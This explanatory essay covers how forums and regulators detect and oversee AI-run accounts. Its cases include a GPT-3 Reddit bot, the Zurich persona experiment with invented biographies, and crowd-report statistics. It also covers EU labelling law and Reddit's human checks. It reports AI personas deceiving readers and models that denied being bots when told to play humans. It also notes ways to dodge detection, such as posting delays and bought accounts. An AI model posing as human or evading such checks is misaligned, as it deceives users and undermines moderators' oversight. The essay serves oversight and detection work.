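In 2020, Reddit users caught an account called thegentlemetre, which ran on GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The account posted about once a minute for more than a week on r/AskReddit, a forum with over 30 million members, according to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020). The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* reports that some of its posts received hundreds of upvotes.

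The exposure began when one user publicly asked how anybody could write so many long, thoughtful posts so fast. Philip Winston, a software engineer, then read the account's posts, recognized GPT-3's style from texts he had seen, and shared his theory on Reddit.

Two people with different knowledge identified the account, without a vote. The first had noticed how fast it posted, which is obvious only from a list of its posts. The second knew what GPT-3's writing looked like, which few people did in 2020. A poll of r/AskReddit would probably have failed, because most readers had seen one post at most and many had approved of it. The public question mattered because it alerted somebody who could check the account.

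Members of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, have more recently used the same kind of evidence against a new account. It had posted two comments on different topics within the same minute, totaling 146 words. Its paragraphs had a similar structure, and every comment contained an em-dash. The account replied that it belonged to a longtime reader who had got carried away after finally joining. Another member objected that some well-known users post just as fast and nobody accuses them.

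That case remained open, and the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person can draft two comments and then submit them in the same minute. One such pair might multiply the odds that an account is AI-run by two or three. Posting every minute for a week is much stronger evidence, because people need to sleep. The case against thegentlemetre therefore grew stronger with every hour it kept posting, and it didn't depend on anyone recognizing machine-written prose.

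Timing is also easy to disguise. Anybody who runs a persona can add a delay, as the Zurich researchers did, or keep it offline at night, like the romantic partners on WhatsApp. An account's age and popularity, which people also trust, are poor evidence that a person runs it because both can be bought. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that a company can buy an old Reddit account and a handful of upvotes. At two cents a vote, about 40 cents is enough to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots tend to quote.

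Contradictions are harder to hide, and finding them now takes less work. Willison (2026), in *Profiling Hacker News users based on their comments*, shows that anyone can download a Hacker News user's last 1,000 comments and ask a language model to describe the user. He calls this "mildly dystopian" because it works on everybody. He wasn't looking for AI-run accounts, but a suspicious member could use the same method to list every hometown, job and illness an account has mentioned. One person could do this in minutes, while a crowd of occasional readers couldn't do it at all. But someone must first suspect the account, unless the forum is willing to profile all its members.

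### When the suspect is a person

Over five days in the DartPost experiment, participants reported 31 of the 86 active people as bots. One report was enough for a person to be counted, and the promise of a bonus may have encouraged guesses, so a forum would probably see fewer false reports. But nine people and 14 bots each received at least five reports, so a moderator who trusted five reports would have mistaken nine people for bots.

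On real forums, false accusations are much harder to count because the truth seldom comes out. Moderators who look into individual cases have the best view of the problem. On Hacker News, which doesn't allow AI-written comments, the moderator who posts as dang explained to a user in 2026 why the site had classified several of the user's posts as AI-generated. He conceded that it is impossible to know for sure, but said the moderators have to use imperfect measures because such posts are flooding the site and its members feel strongly about them.

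In most of the similar cases dang has traced, people had used a tool such as a grammar checker without thinking of it as using AI, and the tool left signs of a language model in their text. Readers had correctly noticed a model's style, but would have been wrong to conclude that no person was behind the account.

Readers who rely on the same signs of AI writing make the same mistakes, and neither more readers nor more posts will correct them. If someone runs every comment through the same grammar checker, every reader sees the same signs in every comment. Many reports against such an account would show only that many people had recognized the tool. A long record helps only if readers look for something a grammar checker doesn't change, such as whether the person's stories stay consistent or whether they can answer a question about last month's argument.

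His sample is obviously biased. He could probably trace only the cases in which a user protested or answered his questions, and people with an innocent explanation are more likely to do that than someone running fifty personas. We therefore can't use the sample to estimate the share of all flagged accounts that belong to people. It does show that experienced readers can mistake an honest member for a persona, and that asking the accused can correct the mistake.

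According to Novaknown, Reddit makes an account prove that a person is behind it, but only when it already suspects a bot. When a flag leads to a check like this instead of a ban, a false accusation causes an innocent member only some trouble, so a forum can act on fewer reports. But the check establishes only that a person controls the account, not that the person writes the posts. The Zurich researchers would have passed it easily, because one of them reviewed every comment before it went online.

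## What this means for overseeing deployed AI agents

Pooled guesses about who is human can help show whether an AI runs an account, but not who is responsible for it or whether it is doing harm. That limit matters more now that people put AI agents online, meaning programs in which a language model decides for itself what to read, whom to answer and what to post. Moderators, platforms, model suppliers and regulators can all restrict such an agent, but they need to know all three things to decide whether they should.

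### Identity and conduct

Logan MacGregor, the r/changemyview member who noticed one of the Zurich accounts, was right that it was a bot but wrong to suspect a foreign government. Nothing in the comments pointed to a Swiss university, and people learned who was responsible because the researchers told the moderators. The Washington Post (2025) reports that a university spokeswoman then confirmed that an ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before.

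Proof that a model wrote the comments wouldn't have settled whether they did harm either. Reddit's rules allow people to write posts with AI, as Novaknown points out. The more serious objections to the experiment concerned its invented biographies, such as that of a rape survivor, and the lack of consent, and a human author could have done the same things. Still, the author's identity can be part of the harm, because a survivor's story deceives readers if the survivor doesn't exist, and one person with a model can tell fifty such stories at once.

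In other cases it hardly matters whether software wrote the posts. In 2019 a Russian operation known as Secondary Infektion used Reddit to plant a leaked dossier about trade talks between Britain and the United States, and the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn used it in his election campaign. Reddit banned 61 accounts and a forum based on information from Graphika, a firm that investigates influence campaigns. A poll of Reddit users on whether those accounts were human would not have revealed the operation, even if every vote had been right.

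Moderators can also act on an account's conduct without knowing who runs the account. In 2018, Reddit banned 944 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, 282 of which had earned some karma. According to Novaknown, Reddit said its routine moderation had already removed 145 of those 282, about half, before the investigation began. That figure is Reddit's own and leaves out any accounts Reddit never discovered.

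Forum members are better placed to report what an account did than whether an AI runs it. Someone who received an insult, a false promise or a request for money knows it happened, but can only infer that the sender is a machine, often from its writing style. A report form could therefore ask what the account did, with links to the posts, and make "I think this is AI" optional. A moderator can check two linked posts that contradict each other about the user's childhood, but can do very little with an accusation alone.

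### When one account in a hundred is AI-run

Suppose a platform wants to know which of its 10,000 accounts are AI-run, and 100 of them are AI-run. As in an earlier example, 25 independent judges examine each account, and each judge flags 40% of AI-run accounts and 10% of human ones.

| Flags needed, out of 25 | AI-run accounts flagged (of 100) | People flagged (of 9,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
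| 6 | 97 | 331 | 23% |
| 7 | 93 | 94 | 50% |
| 8 | 85 | 22 | 79% |
| 9 | 73 | 5 | 94% |

With a threshold of six flags, the crowd finds nearly all the personas but falsely accuses more than three people for each persona it finds. Raising the threshold to nine eliminates almost all of these false accusations but misses about a quarter of the personas. On these figures, a platform can manage a low base rate if it knows its judges' error rates and sets the threshold accordingly.

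However, the 94% precision depends heavily on the judges' independence. Suppose that 99 of the 9,900 people run their comments through a grammar checker, and that each judge flags these people 40% of the time, as often as the personas. The average judge's false positive rate rises only from 10% to 10.3%, which a platform would hardly notice. But the nine-flag rule now misidentifies about 72 of these 99 people as personas, and its precision falls to 49%. A stricter threshold can't fix this, because it clears personas and grammar checker users at the same rate.

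The judges' recall can also fall without anyone noticing. Cresci describes an experiment in which hundreds of experienced social media users recognized 91% of older Twitter bots but only 24% of newer ones. The same research found that platforms had removed 60% of the older bots and 5% of the newer ones. If recall in the example drops from 40% to 24%, the nine-flag rule catches 12 of the 100 personas, and its precision falls to 73%. A platform that tested its judges on older bots would expect the rule to catch many more personas with fewer false accusations.

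Getting enough verdicts on every account is also difficult. Collecting 25 on each of 10,000 accounts means collecting 250,000, and even paid participants on the DartPost network left three quarters of the accounts unreported. With only five judges per account, requiring four flags results in people being wrongly accused about as rarely as requiring nine out of 25. But it catches 9% of the personas instead of 73%, and only 66% of the accounts that reach the threshold are personas.

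Reports are therefore better suited to opening a review than to imposing a penalty. The six-flag rule in the table would be a bad basis for bans, since it would ban 331 people. But it is useful for choosing which accounts to review, because it narrows 10,000 accounts to 428 and raises the share that are AI-run from 1% to 23%.

If the review then correctly confirms 90% of the personas it receives and wrongly confirms 2% of the people, the two steps together catch about 87 personas and accuse about seven people, for a precision of 93%. That is 14 more personas than the nine-flag rule catches, at nearly the same precision. However, at the reading speeds of the five experienced readers described earlier, reading 428 accounts with two hundred comments each would take about 3,000 hours, so moderators would need software to pull out possible contradictions first.

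The review adds something only if it uses evidence that the reporters didn't use, such as posting times or contradictions. A moderator who sees the same tidy style in the same comments will confirm the mistake about the grammar checker.

### Adding software to the reports

Platforms already run detection software, so they will usually combine it with members' reports. La Gatta and colleagues tested this combination on the data from DartPost. They first compared the participants' pooled reports with the classifications of detectors trained on older collections of Twitter bots. The two matched on 46% to 55% of accounts, hardly more often than by chance (Cohen's kappa between 0 and 0.089).

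The researchers conclude that people and software rely on different evidence and find different bots. That may be true, but weak judges making unrelated mistakes would disagree this much too. The pooled reports classified 64.5% of the scored accounts correctly, and the most accurate untuned detector classified 55.8% correctly. Two such judges with unrelated errors would agree on about 52% of accounts. If each were right 90% of the time, they would have to agree on at least 80%.

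A better test of whether they complement each other is whether combining them improves the results. La Gatta and colleagues tried several methods, including late fusion, which takes a weighted average of the probabilities from different detectors. They tried 1,000 random sets of weights and kept the one with the highest F1 on data reserved for this purpose. The hybrid version added the participants' reports to the average as one more source. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and the set of 166 accounts reconstructed earlier.

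| Method | Bots flagged (of 80) | People flagged (of 86) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted human reports | 41 | 20 | 0.672 | 0.645 |
| Late fusion, software only | 54 | 11 | 0.831 | 0.777 |
| Late fusion, software and reports | 54 | 8 | 0.871 | 0.795 |

Adding the reports cleared three people and found no additional bots. If those were the only verdicts that changed, and each change was equally likely to be right or wrong, there would be a one in eight chance that all three were improvements. The weights given to individual reporters were also based on the same answers used for scoring. The gain is therefore too small and uncertain to show that the software needs crowd reports.

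La Gatta and colleagues recommend a different method, meta voting, to platforms. They report an F1 of 0.801 for it, the best in their comparison, but also a precision of 0.741 and a recall of 0.746. F1 can't exceed the average of precision and recall, even when all three figures are averages over several rounds of testing, so meta voting's F1 can be at most 0.744. That is slightly below the 0.749 of the best single detector, a version of Llama.

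Tuning made far more difference than the reports did. The researchers divided the experiment's accounts into five parts and tested the detectors on each part after training them on the other four. Llama's F1 rose from 0.484 to 0.749. But the bots in all five parts belonged to the same four campaigns and acted on the same algorithm's decisions, so the detectors were tested on bots much like those in their training data. A platform facing a new campaign has no such examples to train on, and its software may do no better than the untuned versions.

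Even the tuned hybrid would mostly flag people on a platform where 1% of accounts are AI-run. It wrongly flagged 8 of 86 people, or about 9%. At that rate, only about 7% of the accounts it flagged would be AI-run, compared with 5% for the software alone.

Reports might be more useful as new training examples. In another test, La Gatta and colleagues retrained the detectors each day on accounts from the previous days, using the participants' weighted reports as labels. This made Llama worse on the second and third days, but on the fourth day it raised Llama's F1 by 20% relative to a version without retraining. If the score without retraining was near Llama's overall 0.484, the retrained version scored about 0.58. Retraining a detector on its own confident predictions never raised the score by more than 3% and once lowered it by 7%.

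In some cases, retraining on reports beat what the researchers call "ground-truth supervision", which reached 8.5% for Llama on the fourth day. But the comparison favored the reports. The ground-truth version used only accounts that the detector had already classified correctly, so the detector could not learn from its mistakes, and the reports were again weighted using the true answers. A platform without such weights could teach the detector its members' shared errors. If members keep reporting people who write formal English as a second language, a detector that learns from those reports will start flagging them too.

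La Gatta and colleagues suggest using the combined system to choose which accounts moderators should review. On a large platform, reports and software could send accounts to junior moderators. The system would then use their verdicts to pick out difficult cases for senior moderators. This fits the evidence better than automatic bans would, because a person would still check every flag.

### Requiring AI accounts to identify themselves

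People don't have to guess whether an account is run by AI if it is labelled as such. The European Union has required labelling by law since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, from deployers, who use them. The law firm Stephenson Harwood summarises the final guidelines and sets out what each group must do in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

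Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people, in real time or close to it, must tell those people that they are dealing with an AI. The notice has to appear at the first interaction, for example as a badge next to the text box. Calling the system an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions isn't enough. An autonomous agent must also state whom it is acting for, and repeat this at important steps such as authorization. This last duty is the most useful for oversight because it covers responsibility as well as identity.

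It is less clear how far these rules apply to forums. According to Mondaq, the draft guidelines can cover bots on social networks but exclude cases where someone merely receives an AI's output. The rules seem to cover a persona that argues back within a minute, but they might not cover one that posts an essay and never replies. The Zurich accounts, which waited about 15 minutes before commenting, fall somewhere between these two cases.

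Deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics, health and consumer safety, have a separate duty to label it unless a person has exercised editorial control. Stephenson Harwood notes that this control requires a substantive review, not a cursory check. The Zurich researchers read every comment before it went online. Whether they would have to label those comments today presumably depends on how carefully they read them, and on whether a comment in a debate is meant to inform the public.

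Providers must also put a machine-readable mark in the text, images and sound that their systems generate. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Platforms could check for these marks automatically, but William Fry, another law firm, explains that those who only pass on other people's AI content aren't deployers. The guidelines merely encourage them to preserve the marks.

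Likes and shares are another gap. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, written before the final guidelines, warns that people could mistake agents' likes and shares for genuine human opinion, and that the Act doesn't clearly require labels for them. Crowds can't fill this gap, because a like contains no writing they could judge or check for contradictions.

California's 2018 bot law is narrower. It forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. It generally wouldn't cover a persona that tries to change someone's mind about a moral question.

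The worst operators will ignore disclosure rules. Breaches of Article 50 can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but someone who runs romance scams already risks prison. The models in the WhatsApp study also denied being bots every time when instructed to play a human character. The rules work mainly on companies and researchers who want to stay within the law, though that group would have included the University of Zurich.

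Successful labelling also makes members' reports about the remaining accounts less reliable. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 accounts are AI-run and that 400 of them adopt a label. Before the labels, the six-flag rule from the table would correctly identify 485 personas and misidentify about 317 people as AI, for a precision of 60%. Once the labelled accounts are excluded, it would identify 97 unlabelled personas but still misidentify about 317 people, so its precision would drop to 23%. Moderators who had relied on six flags would need to raise the threshold.

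### Checking that a person is present

A platform can also ask a suspicious account to show that a person is running it. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced such checks on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", as PPC Land (2026) reports. The name tag is an "App" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), Reddit was already removing around 100,000 accounts a day and planned to continue.

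The checks apply only to accounts that lack the label and show signs of automation, such as posting very fast. According to Social Media Today, Huffman said one possible trigger is "web agents", programs that operate a website on a user's behalf. An account that fails may face restrictions. To pass, an account's owner might use a passkey, which typically means unlocking a phone or computer with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. The owner might also use an outside company's biometric check or, less desirably, government ID.

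These methods show different things, and the more intrusive checks give stronger evidence. A passkey suggests that somebody was holding a device at that moment, but it doesn't show whether the same person has forty other accounts. A service such as World ID, which scans people's eyes, can also check whether someone has registered before, so it could limit how many accounts one person verifies.

The main objection is that people have good reasons to be anonymous. A forum member who writes about a rape or an abusive partner may post only because nobody can connect the account to a name, and that is the kind of person the Zurich accounts pretended to be. Even a company that promises not to keep identity data may suffer a leak or receive a court order. Users may also refuse to verify their identity. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026)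 quotes Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian, who agreed that something had to be done about fake content but didn't know how to persuade Reddit's users to accept face scans.

Reddit says it wants to confirm "a person behind the account, not who that person is". Under its plan, an outside service checks that the user is human without learning their username or activity, and Reddit doesn't learn their real name. Biometric Update quotes Reddit's assurance that the checks will be rare and not sitewide.

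This is a reasonable answer for passkeys, which reveal little. It is weaker for government ID, which Novaknown says some users may have to show because of laws in Britain, Australia and some American states. Exceptions also tend to spread. In October 2026 Reddit announced plans to require everyone to log in before browsing, partly to curb automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). Logging in doesn't require a real name, but the change would end the most anonymous way of using the site.

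Reports could worsen the privacy problem if they trigger the checks. In the earlier example of a forum dominated by one party, two thirds of the other party's human members reached the threshold of six flags. If six flags led to an ID check, they would all have to show ID to keep posting. Opponents could also organize reports to drive someone away or unsettle a person in hiding. A platform can limit the damage by asking for a passkey first, and by requiring some evidence besides the number of reports, such as inhuman posting times, before it demands anything more.

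### Linking agents to their operators

To know whom to contact when an agent misbehaves, an overseer needs a record that connects the agent with the person or company running it. A label or fingerprint alone doesn't provide that connection. Reddit's labelling scheme creates such a record for cooperative developers. Reddit asks them to register their apps, partly so that its staff know how to contact them. It also encourages people to use separate accounts for automation and for themselves, which lets a moderator stop the program without silencing its owner.

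If the accounts in the Zurich case had been registered, a moderator who received a complaint about one comment could have asked the operator to explain it, and would have learned that the same team ran the other accounts. Without a record, moderators have to become suspicious of each account separately, and removing one doesn't help them predict where the next will appear.

Where operators don't register, platforms can look for signs that one operator controls several accounts. Cresci writes that from about 2012, researchers moved from judging accounts individually to searching groups of accounts for synchronized behavior. A persona that seems human by itself may post at the same moments as twenty others. This method has trouble with small, loosely coordinated groups, and it can misclassify well-organized human campaigners as bots. But its errors should overlap less with those of the people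 who file reports, because it uses evidence that no individual reader can see.

A company that supplies a model over the internet may also have records of which customer requested a given text. These records could directly show who is responsible for the text, but they raise the same privacy concerns as identity checks. For example, a dissident might use an agent to translate and post messages, and a list of agents and their owners would be useful to the government the dissident is hiding from.

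One way to reduce that danger is to divide the information, much as Reddit proposes for proof of personhood. The platform could show a code for each agent while the supplier keeps the customer's name, and the two would combine their records only after somebody upheld a complaint about the agent. A moderator could still block every account with that code without learning the name. This protects operators only as far as they can trust whoever decides on complaints. It also doesn't cover people who run an openly available model on their own computers, since no supplier has a record of what they generate.
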